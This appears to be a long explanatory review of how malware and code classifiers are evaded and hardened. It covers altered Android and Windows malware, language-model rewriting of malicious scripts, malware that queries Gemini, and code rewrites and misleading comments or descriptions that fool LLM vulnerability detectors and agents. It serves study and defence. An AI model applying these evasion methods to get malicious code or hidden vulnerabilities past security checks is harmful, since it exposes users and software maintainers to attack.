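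Attacks were less successful on Windows programs, where the best sequence of changes worked on 298 of 992 files (30%). The attackers had only ten kinds of change available, and Windows files break easily when edited without the source code. One sequence left 301 files unable to run. The gap between 98% and 30% seems to reflect the tools for altering each kind of program more than the quality of the two classifiers.

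### Training on the attack

Defenders can target a change that attackers reuse, much as they could target the Mutation Engine's recurring patterns. Labaca-Castro and colleagues trained classifiers on malware altered with the strongest universal changes they could find, then searched for new universal changes that would work against the hardened classifiers. They compared this with adversarial training on altered feature values that need not correspond to any real program. In the table, "neural network" means a more flexible classifier that uses DREBIN's features.

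| Classifier | TPR at 1% FPR | Evasion, one change | Evasion, ten changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 85.5% | 98.7% | 100% |
| DREBIN, trained on real changes | 76.1% | 17.4% | 82.6% |
| Neural network | 90.0% | 78.8% | 99.5% |
| Neural network, trained on altered numbers only | 34.7% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Neural network, trained on altered numbers and ordinary malware | 87.7% | 18.4% | 66.6% |
| Neural network, trained on real changes | 87.1% | 1.6% | 19.7% |

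The last row shows the best trade-off. Evasion falls from 99.5% to about 20%, while detection of unaltered malware drops by roughly 3 points. The classifier in the fourth row has the lowest evasion rate but misses two thirds of ordinary malware, so it would be useless in practice. DREBIN itself improves much less, since a single set of weights can adapt only a little. On Windows, similar training cut evasion from 20% to 1.5%, while detection at a 0.1% FPR fell from 93.0% to 85.3%.

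Labaca-Castro and colleagues describe this as patching known weaknesses and offer no guarantee against kinds of change the defender did not train on. They also leave open whether it helps against attacks tailored to each app. In 2024, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues still considered the effects of adversarial training under-explored in this field (*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*).

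In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) hardened seven Android detectors, including DREBIN's SVM and Sec-SVM, over 15 rounds of attack and retraining, then tested each with two white-box attackers. After training on varied attacks from a learning system, the detectors let through 9.9% of malware altered by a fresh version of that attacker and 16.3% from an attacker not included in the training. After training on a simpler attack that always takes the most promising next step, they let through 62.4% and 35.6%, respectively. The simpler attack kept producing similar examples, so the detectors learned to block only a few ways of evading them.

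All of this assumes that the attacker draws on the same collection of changes as the defender. McFadden and colleagues also hardened detectors using only half of the collection. As they gradually gave the attacker the other half, evasion rose from 8.7% to 91.3%. The detectors had learned to resist little beyond the changes they were trained on. This is probably the most important result for defenders, because they can't know which changes a criminal has available.

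Hardening also made the detectors worse at first at detecting ordinary malware. The average F1 score in the first month of use fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and Sec-SVM's fell from 0.79 to 0.61. Over three years, though, the hardened detectors averaged 0.30, slightly better than the originals' 0.27. Both scores are poor, even without deliberate attacks, because apps and malware changed while the detectors stayed the same.

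Retraining every month on new samples raised the three-year F1 to 0.50 but left the detectors almost as easy to evade as before. When McFadden and colleagues added fresh attack examples to the monthly update, F1 was 0.49 and the average evasion rate was 0.6%. That evasion rate overstates the strength of the defence, because the attacker learned its strategy at the start and never updated it, while the defender updated every month.

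### Malware that every product missed at first

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) includes real malware that at first escaped detection, whereas the experiments above all use malware that researchers altered. The benchmark has more than 3.2 million files in six formats, first submitted between September 2023 and December 2024 to VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. A separate "challenge" set contains 6,315 malicious files, 256 of them for Android, that none of the products flagged at first. When VirusTotal scanned them again at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each one.

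The basic classifier that Joyce and colleagues trained caught 94.5% of the malware in the ordinary test set at a 1% false positive rate. On the challenge set, AUROC across all file types fell from 0.997 to 0.954, and AUROC for a classifier trained only on Android apps fell from 0.987 to 0.910.

Joyce and colleagues prefer to measure the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects what share of flags are right as the classifier catches more malware. On this measure, the Android classifier's score fell from 0.99 on the ordinary test set to 0.24 on the challenge version. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty of the challenge set, because malware made up half of the ordinary set but only about 1% of the challenge set, and a lower base rate makes a larger share of flags wrong, as it did with the essays. The low score still gives a fair idea of how many false alarms an operator would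 face when looking for rare evasive apps among many harmless ones.

The most successful malware is also either missing from the set or mislabeled, because a file that still evaded every product at the second scan counted as harmless. The files are evidence that evasion happened, but not of how. Some may belong to new families that no product had seen, without any deliberate attempt to fool a classifier. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) instead uses malware that researchers altered on purpose and sorted by family and type.

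### One model and a whole product

Antivirus companies can fairly answer most of these attacks by saying that nobody runs DREBIN alone, so an app that gets past one check still has to get past the others. Joyce and colleagues report that the products on VirusTotal combine signatures, rules of thumb and machine learning. A product on a user's device can also watch what a program does and check its reputation, such as who signed it and how many other people have it.

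Changing how an app's code looks does little against a monitor that tracks the app's behaviour, as was also true of viruses in the 1990s. It is also hard to fake a good reputation by adding code, because every altered copy is a new file that nobody has seen before.

Suppose an altered app has a 90% chance of passing the static classifier, a 20% chance of passing the behaviour monitor and a 50% chance of passing the reputation check. If the three results are independent, the app passes all three checks 9% of the time, but an evaluation of the static classifier alone would give an evasion rate of 90%.

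Behavioural classifiers also have weaknesses. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied a model in the pipeline of a well-known commercial antivirus that judges programs from reports of their behaviour. They found that this type of detection can be evaded and that it learns spurious correlations, patterns in the training data that have nothing to do with whether a program is malicious.

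In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues attacked two behavioural classifiers for Windows in a laboratory, with success rates of up to 99%. The altered malware kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases. Unlike static attacks, theirs had to handle programs that can behave differently each time they run, so a change that works in one run may fail in the next. In their early experiments, fooling the final classifier was not enough to evade the detection system around it. That system consisted of a test environment and one model, and was much simpler than a commercial product.

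The independence assumption is also doubtful, because detectors evidently miss some of the same files. The files in the EMBER2024 challenge set evaded about 70 products at once, and were then also hard to detect for a new classifier that hadn't been used to select them. VirusTotal doesn't reproduce everything an installed product does, so the files might still have been caught on a protected machine. But the overlap suggests that a second static scanner helps less than multiplying the miss rates would imply, and that defenders gain more from a check that uses a different kind of evidence.

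### Do criminals use these methods?

There is little evidence that attackers use these methods in practice. Labaca-Castro and colleagues built their experiment around a hypothetical service that sells universal changes to malware authors, and the case for "adversarial-malware as a service" rests on how quickly researchers could produce the apps. In the phishing case that NIST describes, the attackers needed only cropping and blurring.

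The challenge set shows that criminals do evade detectors, but they may have little reason to use optimisation to do it. In tests by McFadden and colleagues, ordinary change alone lowered the average F1 of an unmaintained detector from 0.80 in its first month to 0.27 over three years. A criminal can often evade such a detector just by writing new malware. Sophisticated attacks become worth the effort when the defender retrains often and keeps up with new families, so the best-maintained products are the most likely to face them.

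## Malicious scripts rewritten by language models

Researchers who altered Android and Windows malware had to edit finished programs, which break easily when edited without the source code. Scripts are easier to alter. JavaScript, which runs inside web pages, reaches the victim's computer as source code, so anyone who finds a malicious script can read and rewrite it. Language models can rewrite scripts because they handle code much as they handle other text.

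Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, tested the use of language models to rewrite malicious scripts in 2024. At the time, it thought models struggled to write malware from scratch but could easily disguise existing malware. The first view is now out of date. In its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had high confidence that criminals had used a model to find a previously unknown software flaw and write a program to exploit it.

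### The Unit 42 experiment

For *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (December 2024), Unit 42 had a language model rewrite a few hundred malicious JavaScript samples. The target was Palo Alto's own classifier, a neural network that scores a script without running it. The rewriting changed the classifier's verdict from malicious to harmless for 88% of the samples. If there were 300 samples, the margin of sampling error would be about 4 percentage points either way.

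The malware also had to keep working, a constraint the Android researchers call preserved semantics. Unit 42 checked each rewrite with a tool that simulates many of the paths a script could take and lists what it would do, such as sending the visitor to another page. The team discarded any version that behaved differently from the original. This is better evidence than the Android researchers got by installing and starting their altered apps, though a simulation can still miss behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. The 88% is therefore the result for a model combined with a checking tool. A model working alone would presumably have broken some of the scripts.

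Unit 42 had another advantage over most criminals because it owned the classifier and used its scores to guide the rewriting. An outside attacker would usually learn, at most, whether the commercial product had blocked a script. The 88% is therefore closer to a worst case than to the chance that a given criminal's rewrite gets through.

Some evidence suggests that the rewrites also worked on classifiers whose scores Unit 42 did not use. The team uploaded one phishing script to VirusTotal before and after rewriting it. Thirteen products flagged the original, but none flagged the new version, even four days later. Unit 42 reports significant reductions in detections for its other samples too, but gives no average. One script isn't enough to estimate how often the rewrites evade detection, and the products on VirusTotal lack some of the defences they have on a customer's machine.

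Palo Alto sells the detector that came out of this work, so it benefits if readers believe the threat is serious and the fix is good. The attack result is still credible, because academic researchers with no product to sell evaded static Android classifiers at similar or higher rates.

### Training on the rewrites

To defend against these attacks, Unit 42 collected real phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier, generated 10,000 rewritten versions and added them to the classifier's training data. Retraining raised the classifier's detection rate by 10% on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later.

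This tests how well the classifier copes with newer malware, which isn't quite the same as how well it resists rewriting by a language model. Criminals were already altering their scripts by hand and with older tools, and many of the later samples were probably made without AI. Unit 42 suggests that training on the rewrites taught the classifier to pay less attention to surface changes, whatever their source. In November 2024 the retrained classifier caught several phishing scripts that were not yet on VirusTotal. Most were slight variations on older scripts, and one closely resembled a script from May 2022.

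So model-written variants may be useful training data even if criminals never use a model. Detectors become less accurate as malware changes, so an easy way to simulate some of that change in advance would be valuable.

The 10% increase is hard to interpret precisely. If the original detection rate was 80%, the new rate could be 88% or 90%, and Unit 42 doesn't give the original rate. It also doesn't give the false positive rate, so some of the gain may have come with more false alarms.

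Unit 42 also doesn't report repeating the attack on the retrained classifier, so there is no figure to compare with the 88%. A language model can produce a lot of variety, which helped when McFadden and colleagues hardened Android detectors. But those detectors did badly on changes that were missing from their training, and an attacker with a different model or different instructions might make changes that the classifier's training also missed.

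### Malware that requests its own rewrites

In the Unit 42 experiment, the rewriting happened before the script would have reached a victim. Malware could instead request a new version of itself from a language model after infecting a machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, an attempt at this that Google found in early June 2025.

PROMPTFLUX is a dropper, a program that installs other software on a victim's computer. It includes a component for requesting code changes from Gemini, Google's language model, that would help it evade antivirus products. One version was meant to have Gemini rewrite the entire program every hour. That would make it metamorphic, like the viruses from around 2000 that rewrote their own code. Its author, however, would not have to build a rewriting engine, which had been too difficult for most virus writers.

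Google classed PROMPTFLUX as experimental. Its author had disabled the function that would replace the old code with the new, and had limited how often the program could contact Gemini. The version Google found couldn't compromise a device or a network.

Keeping PROMPTFLUX working through hourly rewrites might have been harder than the idea suggests. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of leaving the program functional, the chance that it still worked would be about 79% after a day (0.99²⁴) and about 18% after a week. Unit 42 avoided this problem by testing every version and discarding the failures. Google mentions an instruction to keep the essential parts of PROMPTFLUX, but no test of whether the result runs.

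PROMPTFLUX also depended on Google, which could disable the accounts and other assets behind it. Google says it also used the case to strengthen its classifiers and teach Gemini to refuse such requests. By contrast, nobody could take back the Mutation Engine once Dark Avenger had given virus writers a copy. An attacker could avoid depending on a provider by running an openly available model on their own server, but would then have to maintain it.

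A later program called HONESTCUE used Gemini differently. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for February, it asked the model for the code that would download and start a second piece of malware. It then ran the answer in memory, which left no file of that code on the disk for a scanner to examine. Each request could pass for an ordinary programming question, so a model provider would have trouble recognising it. Google thinks HONESTCUE was probably a proof of concept by one person or a small group, partly because a single VirusTotal account had submitted the samples. (Google's May report credits HONESTCUE with rewriting itself, in words that closely match the earlier description of PROMPTFLUX. The February account is much more detailed and is probably the one to trust.)

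### Decoy code in real intrusions

Attackers have used model-written code to hide malware in real operations, but in a simpler way. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group confirmed that intruders with suspected links to Russia had used two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of apparently model-written code that plays no part in the attack.

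Such filler could work the same way as the code from ordinary apps that researchers added to Android malware, but the attackers don't seem to have used it very carefully. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving status 32 times. CANFAIL contains comments, apparently written by the model, that mark particular blocks of code as unused. Google infers that the attacker asked the model for inert code.

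An attacker can delete comments in seconds, so defenders shouldn't expect attackers to keep leaving them in. Repetition is a more durable clue, because the attacker needs a lot of pointless code and a model asked to write it may well repeat itself.

Defenders also had chances to catch CANFAIL before analyzing its script. Security Affairs' *Suspected Russian hackers deploy CANFAIL malware against Ukraine* quotes Google's account that a phishing email linked to an archive on Google Drive, which held a JavaScript file named to look like a PDF. A mail filter can flag that delivery method whatever the script contains.

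Google's reports cover several other families, and it helps to separate those that attackers have used from those that researchers found under development.

| Family | What the model contributed | Status in Google's reports |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware, on request | Development or testing |
| HONESTCUE | Code for the second stage, on request | Probably a proof of concept |
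| PROMPTLOCK | Ransomware scripts, on request | Proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands for collecting files, on request | Used against Ukraine |
| CANFAIL | Decoy code, written in advance | Used against Ukraine |
| LONGSTREAM | Decoy code, written in advance | Used against Ukraine |
| COINBAIT | Much of a phishing kit, written in advance | Used by criminals |

None of the families in use had a model rewrite the malware after infection. PROMPTSTEAL, used by the Russian government-backed group APT28, comes closest. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation, but it used the model to generate commands to run, not to rewrite its own code. Like PROMPTFLUX, it depended on a model hosted by another company, which it probably accessed with stolen tokens.

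"Used" in the table means only that attackers deployed the malware. Google gives no detection rates for CANFAIL or LONGSTREAM with and without the decoy code, so it is unclear whether that code helped the malware evade detection.

### A phishing campaign with disguised code

Microsoft has published an account of how its products stopped a phishing campaign that it detected on 18 August 2025. The campaign was aimed mainly at organisations in the United States, and its emails came from a small business's hijacked account. The attachment looked like a PDF but was an SVG, an image format that can contain JavaScript. The attackers disguised the file's code as a business dashboard and hid the working instructions in a long string of words such as "revenue" and "shares".

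Microsoft lists five signals it used to detect the campaign. The emails had the same address as sender and recipient, with the real targets hidden. The attachment had a suspicious type and name. The code led to a domain that Microsoft had already linked to phishing, and the site tracked and profiled visitors in a suspicious way. Microsoft also counted the use of obfuscation itself as a signal.

Only that last signal concerned how the code looked, and Microsoft could use it without recognising the particular disguise, which was new. Rewriting the script differently would have left the other four signals unchanged. To avoid them, the attackers would have needed a new domain, a different way of sending the emails and a different attachment, and a language model that only rewrites code provides none of these.

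This was one limited campaign, and Microsoft chose to write about a success. The case illustrates why changing a script's surface may not be enough to evade detection, but it can't show how often similar campaigns get through.

Microsoft's analysts suspected that a model had written the code, so they analyzed it with the company's own AI tool, Security Copilot, whose output supported their suspicion. The output listed long descriptive names with random endings, more structure than the task needed, and formal comments that explained little. These are reasonable clues, but nobody outside the attackers' group knows whether a model wrote the code, and Microsoft gives no error rate for Security Copilot at detecting model-written code. The evidence that a model wrote it is therefore weaker than the evidence about how Microsoft blocked the emails.

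### Old traces and new ones

A language model can make malicious code harder to recognise by rewriting it to remove the traces left by standard obfuscation tools. Criminals have long used these tools, which scramble a program in predictable ways. Defenders know the tools and can often recognise their output, as they did with the Mutation Engine's.

Unit 42 compared the two kinds of disguise by measuring entropy, or how random a text is. The standard formula is

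H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the text made up of the i-th character. A text that uses 64 different characters equally often has an entropy of 6 bits per character. Ordinary writing and code score lower because some characters are much more common than others, while strings of random-looking names and encoded data push the score up. In Unit 42's test, the model's rewrites had entropy close to that of the original scripts, and the output of a standard tool had noticeably more. A detector that treats high entropy as a warning would therefore lose one of its clues when a criminal switches from the tool to a model.

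However, a model can leave traces of its own. The exploit that Google attributed to a model in May 2026 came with tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score. The phishing kit COINBAIT contained wordy log messages describing its theft of passwords, and Google considers these messages a unique fingerprint for that family. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports a similar case from the security company Huntress. An intruder had used a script titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which had a placeholder server name, several redundant fallback methods and excessive colours in its output.

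Both effects can occur in the same file, and which one matters more depends on the detector. A detector built to find scrambled code will probably do worse on model-written scripts until its developers retrain it, while one trained to recognize patterns typical of a model's code may do better.

Still, traces of a language model are weaker evidence than the Mutation Engine's decryptors were. Only viruses contained those decryptors, so recognising one was enough to identify a file as malicious, but programmers also use language models to write harmless scripts. Suppose that 100 of a hypothetical 10,000 scripts are malicious, and that traces of a model appear in half of the malicious scripts and 40% of the harmless ones. Then 50 malicious scripts and 3,960 harmless ones have the traces. A script with them has a 1.2% chance of being malicious, barely above the 1% for a script picked at random.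 The problem gets worse as more ordinary code comes from models. Fingerprints of a particular malware family, such as COINBAIT's log messages, avoid it because harmless programs don't contain them.

The published cases probably also exaggerate how often model-written malware contains these traces. Analysts identify such malware largely by the traces, so if a more careful attacker left none, the reports would not describe the malware as model-written.

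### How much reaches real computers

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) comes closest to a field measurement. The team collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and searched for them in records from its customers' computers. Only 12 (3%) turned up. Palo Alto's products raised alerts for all 12, and Unit 42 reports that they blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. Most of the other 393 were research demonstrations, files companies used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI brand name attached.

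Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but doesn't help the malware evade detection. Its 88% result is compatible with this conclusion because that experiment tested one classifier that reads code, while the customers' computers also had protection that watches what programs do and runs suspicious files in a test environment.

The most widespread of the 12 samples, a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations, shows how these layers worked together. A valid digital signature from its publisher initially kept the static check from flagging it. Other checks detected that the publisher was rare among the customer's programs and that the file's entropy was near the maximum, a sign of compressed or encrypted contents. A test run in the cloud then confirmed that the application was malicious.

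Detecting all twelve samples doesn't rule out a true detection rate well below 100%. A detector with a true rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of catching 12 independent samples in a row. These samples weren't independent, since seven were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec. If each of the five families is treated as a single trial, a true rate of about 55% would give the same 5% chance of a perfect result.

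The sample also provides little evidence about rewriting. Unit 42 included one file only because it had arrived alongside AI-themed bait. FunkSec is more relevant, because several researchers believe a model wrote part of it, and its author built seven versions in six days. Unit 42 takes this speed as a sign of AI assistance. It might be, but a programmer making small changes can easily produce one new version a day without help.

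A more serious problem is that Unit 42 searched for exact copies. It identified each sample by its hash, a short code computed from the file's entire contents, which changes if even one character does. If a criminal had a model write a fresh variant for every victim, searching for one variant's hash would miss the others. The method therefore undercounts the behaviour that would make language models most useful for evasion. The endpoint records also end in June 2025, the month Google found PROMPTFLUX, so they don't cover the following year.

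Such a search would miss the script that Huntress recovered from an intrusion on 3 June 2026. SC Media notes that signatures are ineffective against a script generated for a single use. But the rest of the intrusion was conventional. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials, used the script to map the organisation's network and took data out through legitimate cloud tools. A defender could have looked for any of these actions without knowing what the script looked like.

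Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for November describes a later move by attackers towards autonomous systems made up of several AI agents. The defences that worked in the Microsoft and Unit 42 cases relied heavily on what attackers did, so these systems could matter more than rewriting if they let attackers vary their actions as easily as they now vary their code.

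Unit 42's count covers a single period, so it can't show whether detection has become harder since criminals began using language models. A better measure would track the share of new malicious files that every scanner missed at first, which is the criterion for the EMBER2024 challenge set. If rewriting were defeating scanners on a large scale, that share should rise over time, although new malware made without language models could also cause a rise.

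## Code reviewers and vulnerability detectors tested on rewritten programs

Security products often catch rewritten malware by what it does when it runs, but a code reviewer usually judges a program before anyone runs it. Language models now do some of this reviewing, and *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) describes them as automated pass/fail checkpoints that code must clear before it joins a project. If these models respond to how code looks rather than what it does, a change of style could change the verdict.

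Researchers test code reviewers and vulnerability detectors on programs rewritten without changing their behaviour. For example, one program might sum a list of numbers by going through the list and adding each number to a running total. Another version might keep a counter, add the number at that position to the total, raise the counter by one and repeat until the list ends. Both give the same sum for every list, so turning one into the other is a behaviour-preserving transformation.

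Even this change can introduce a bug. If the loop is meant to skip negative numbers, a careless rewrite may also skip the step that raises the counter, and the program then loops forever on the first negative number. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* and check the context of each change before making it.

### Clone detectors

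A code clone detector checks whether two programs do the same thing. Programmers use these tools to find duplicated code so they can fix a bug in every copy. They are well suited to tests on rewritten programs because they are meant to compare behaviour.

Xu and colleagues measure accuracy with F1. Let TP be the clone pairs that a detector flags, FN the clone pairs it misses, and FP the other pairs it wrongly flags. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), recall is TP / (TP + FN), which is the true positive rate, and

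F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

If a detector flags 80 of 100 clone pairs and 20 pairs that aren't clones, its F1 is 160/200, or 80%.

One study tested 14 detectors on three collections of Java and C programs. Four process code as a sequence of words and symbols, four use its grammatical structure, and two also use the flow of data through the program. The other four are language models that received both programs and a short instruction.

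Xu and colleagues rewrote the programs using 51 rules, including renaming variables, reordering independent statements, adding code with no effect and replacing loops with equivalent ones. They ran 1,165 of the complete programs before and after rewriting and found no difference in behaviour on 5,282 inputs. They did not use the detectors to guide the rewriting, so the study tested how fragile the detectors were to ordinary changes, not to a targeted attack.

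In 25 cases, a detector other than a language model scored above 90% F1 on one of the collections before any rules were applied. Applying all the rules together lowered the score by at least 10 points in 21 of those cases. The table gives some results for Java programs from a programming contest.

| Detector | What it uses | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Words and symbols | 94.1% | 19.9% |
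| ASTNN | Grammatical structure | 93.0% | 28.8% |
| FA-AST | Structure and flow | 99.0% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language model | 83.7% | 68.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 99.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Language model | 98.5% | 57.6% |
| Jev | Language model | 99.8% | 91.4% |

The language models' scores all fell less than those of the other detectors here, though not all detectors were tested on the same pairs. On Java methods from ordinary software projects, three of the four language models scored only 30% to 41% before rewriting. GPT-OSS-20B and Jev barely changed, but that means little at such low scores. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell by half, from 29.7% to 14.8%.

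The figure of 21 out of 25 probably understates the problem. Two of the four exceptions were ASTNN and a related detector on the same Java methods. Their scores fell by less than 8 points, to about 88.6%, but they were then labeling almost 99% of the non-clone pairs as clones. The reported error rates imply that about 80% of the pairs in this test were clones, so a detector that labeled every pair a clone would also score about 88.6%.

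Scores on the original programs did not predict robustness well. On the C programs, CodeBERT scored 99.7% and xASTNN, a structural detector, scored 99.3%. After rewriting, CodeBERT scored 52.9% and xASTNN 90.4%. A detector that relies on naming habits can do as well on an ordinary benchmark as one that has learned what programs do. *SoK* (2025) likewise found little correlation between vulnerability detectors' accuracy on ordinary code and their robustness.

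Truncation explains some of the loss, but not all of it. CodeBERT and two other detectors cut off programs that exceed a length limit, and rewriting often makes programs longer. On the contest programs, CodeBERT changed a correct "clone" verdict 15.8% of the time when a rewrite pushed the program over the limit, and 8.8% of the time when it didn't.

### Agents that search for vulnerabilities

Finding a security flaw is harder than comparing two programs. The best tools for it are now AI agents that can explore a whole codebase and run code. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent could find a flaw in one version of a project and miss the same flaw in the next. In one case, a developer had only moved a few lines into a separate function.

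The researchers collected common kinds of edit from 2,047 real changes to C and C++ programs and used the 21 most frequent, which developers make to reorganise code, make it more robust or speed it up. A language model applied these edits to programs with known flaws. The researchers then rebuilt each program, ran its own tests and confirmed that an input known to trigger the flaw still did so. An agent succeeded only if it produced an input that crashed the flawed version but not the repaired one, so it couldn't score by guessing.

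Across six combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. The best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, fell from 63.3% to 36.8%, and to 20.0% when three kinds of edit were combined. With four times the budget, the gap was still about 20 points. In about 80% of its failures on six tasks examined more closely, it stopped with an input that triggered nothing. In the rest, it ran out of budget.

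It is unclear how many programs each of these figures is based on. Zhu and colleagues describe selecting 186 tasks from 186 projects, but their count of changed lines covers only 17 or 18 samples for each kind of edit. Results were stable across repeated attempts, but that doesn't show how the agents would do on other programs. The software around a model may also affect its robustness. *A Jagged Frontier* (2026) tested agents that repair code and found that Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust models in one framework and the most brittle in another.

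Zhu and colleagues present their method as protection against unwanted scanning. Many organisations can't afford to search their own software with the best agents, and rewriting it might slow down attackers who can. The flaw is still there, so rewriting can only delay them. The owner's agent would also have more trouble with the rewritten version, but the owner could scan the original. A project that accepts code from strangers can't do this, because it receives only the version they submit.

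### When rewriting helps the reviewer

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) got a more mixed result in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*. They tested 15 language models on 565 flawed programs in four programming languages, before and after changes to layout, data handling and the order of execution. A model succeeded if it named the right type of flaw.

In 7.5% to 10.7% of cases, depending on the collection, rewriting made the model miss a flaw it had previously found, and in 6.4% to 8.1% it made the model find a flaw it had previously missed. Overall success therefore changed little, although some deep structural changes lowered it much more than others. Li and colleagues suggest that rewriting sometimes removes misleading surface cues.

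The models were older than those in Zhu and colleagues' study, but the choice of tasks may explain more of the difference. Zhu and colleagues used only tasks that their best agent could solve in the original code, so rewriting the code could lower success rates a lot but raise them only a little.

Li and colleagues also tried counting any reported flaw as a success, even one of the wrong type. Under this rule, rewriting the programs usually improved the scores, and one model went from 39% to 80% on a collection of C programs. The higher scores don't necessarily show better detection, because the scoring covered only flawed programs, and a model that reported flaws more often, whether or not they existed, would also improve. *LLMxCPG* (2025) reports a similar shift for another detector on a related C and C++ collection, where rewriting raised recall but lowered precision.

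Text around the code can also have this effect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes an experiment by Shahriar and colleagues in which notes about a function's author or an earlier analysis swayed all eight models. The notes mainly changed how readily the models flagged code, and had less effect on how well they distinguished flawed code from safe code. Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers by repeatedly refining misleading descriptions of the proposed changes. However, in a test of 100 samples, Thornton found that misleading comments had no significant effect on the strongest models.

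### Malicious packages

Attackers upload malicious packages to public repositories such as PyPI, the main source of the Python packages that programmers use to build software. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, trained a classifier that caught 95.3% of malicious Python packages at a 1% false positive rate. Its detection rate fell to 24.3% when they disguised text inside the packages, renamed items and added useless code, using the classifier's scores to guide the changes.

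Adversarial training raised this to 86.8%, even though Montaruli and colleagues ran a new attack against the retrained classifier. Detection of unaltered packages stayed at about 95%. However, the new attack used the same types of change as the training, and hardened Android malware detectors did badly when attackers could make changes that the detectors hadn't been trained on.

The benefit of adversarial training was much smaller on real uploads. Over 80 days, PyPI received 122,398 package releases, of which 354 were malicious. The original classifier found 242 of these and the retrained one found 246, each with about 1,210 false alarms. Montaruli and colleagues chose the share of altered packages in the training data that did best on these same uploads, and the nine other shares they tried all did worse than no adversarial training. On later uploads, the retrained classifier found 153 malicious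 packages and the original found 147.

The gain was small partly because most attackers weren't using these disguises. Only 26% of the malicious packages that either classifier found showed signs of them. The retrained classifier found six more of the disguised packages and two fewer of the others.

False alarms limit how a repository can use any such tool. PyPI ended an earlier malware-scanning pilot after two years because it raised too many. Set to a 0.1% false positive rate, the final version of Montaruli and colleagues' classifier found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised about 2.2 false alarms, few enough for a person to check in minutes.

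### Normalising code before judging it

A defender can try to undo a rewrite by first converting the code to a standard form, as antivirus scanners did with metamorphic viruses. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of this by having the agent rewrite each program to make flaws easier to find, then search it. When told which change had been made, the agent recovered 25.9 points of success on artificial changes such as renaming, but only 3.5 points on edits modelled on real development work. Sensibly reorganised code gives the agent nothing to undo, unlike a meaningless variable name, which obviously needs fixing.

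Removing comments is a simpler kind of normalisation. *Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that separating code from unverifiable comments protects a model better than telling it to distrust them. However, removing all comments also discards accurate ones, which may help a reviewer.

Detectors can also work from a description of the code's behaviour. IntelGuard, the system in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026), finds code that leads to sensitive operations, has a language model describe what that code does, and compares the description with expert accounts of known attacks. Its accuracy on Python packages fell from 99.0% to 96.5% after rewriting, while a conventional classifier's fell from 94.8% to 85.4%. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that adding similar knowledge to an existing tool raised its accuracy on disguised code from 51% to 90.5%.

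Most of IntelGuard's drop in performance came from false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 0.5% of harmless packages before rewriting and 4.3% after. The higher rate would be far too high for PyPI, though most harmless packages there are not disguised.

### Voting over many versions

A defender can make many versions of a program and take a vote instead of looking for one standard form. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, make 100 copies of a program, randomly alter most of the names in each, and use the majority verdict. This cut the success rate of attacks on a defect-detection model from 42.4% to 9.7%. With two defenses based on further training, the rates were 21.8% and 27.3%.

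The method also comes with a guarantee. Suppose a program has *h* names and each copy keeps *k* of them. If an attacker changes *r* names, the share of copies that keep at least one changed name is

β = 1 − C(*h* − *r*, *k*) / C(*h*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Only these copies can change their vote. If *p* is the share of copies that vote for the right answer, the verdict is safe as long as *p*(1 − β) is above one half. (The full version allows for error in estimating *p*.) With ten names, one kept in each copy and *p* = 95%, an attacker could change four names without changing the verdict, but perhaps not five.

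In practice, the guarantee covered an average of 1.63 names per program, out of an average of 6.55, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who renames everything. It may also be weaker than it looks, because the proof treats the names that a copy doesn't keep as completely hidden. The method only edits characters in those names, which can leave traces of what the attacker chose.

Voting took about 0.7 seconds per program, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for the training-based methods. Accuracy barely changed from its original 62%, so even a robust verdict from such a model is often wrong.

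### Running and analysing the code

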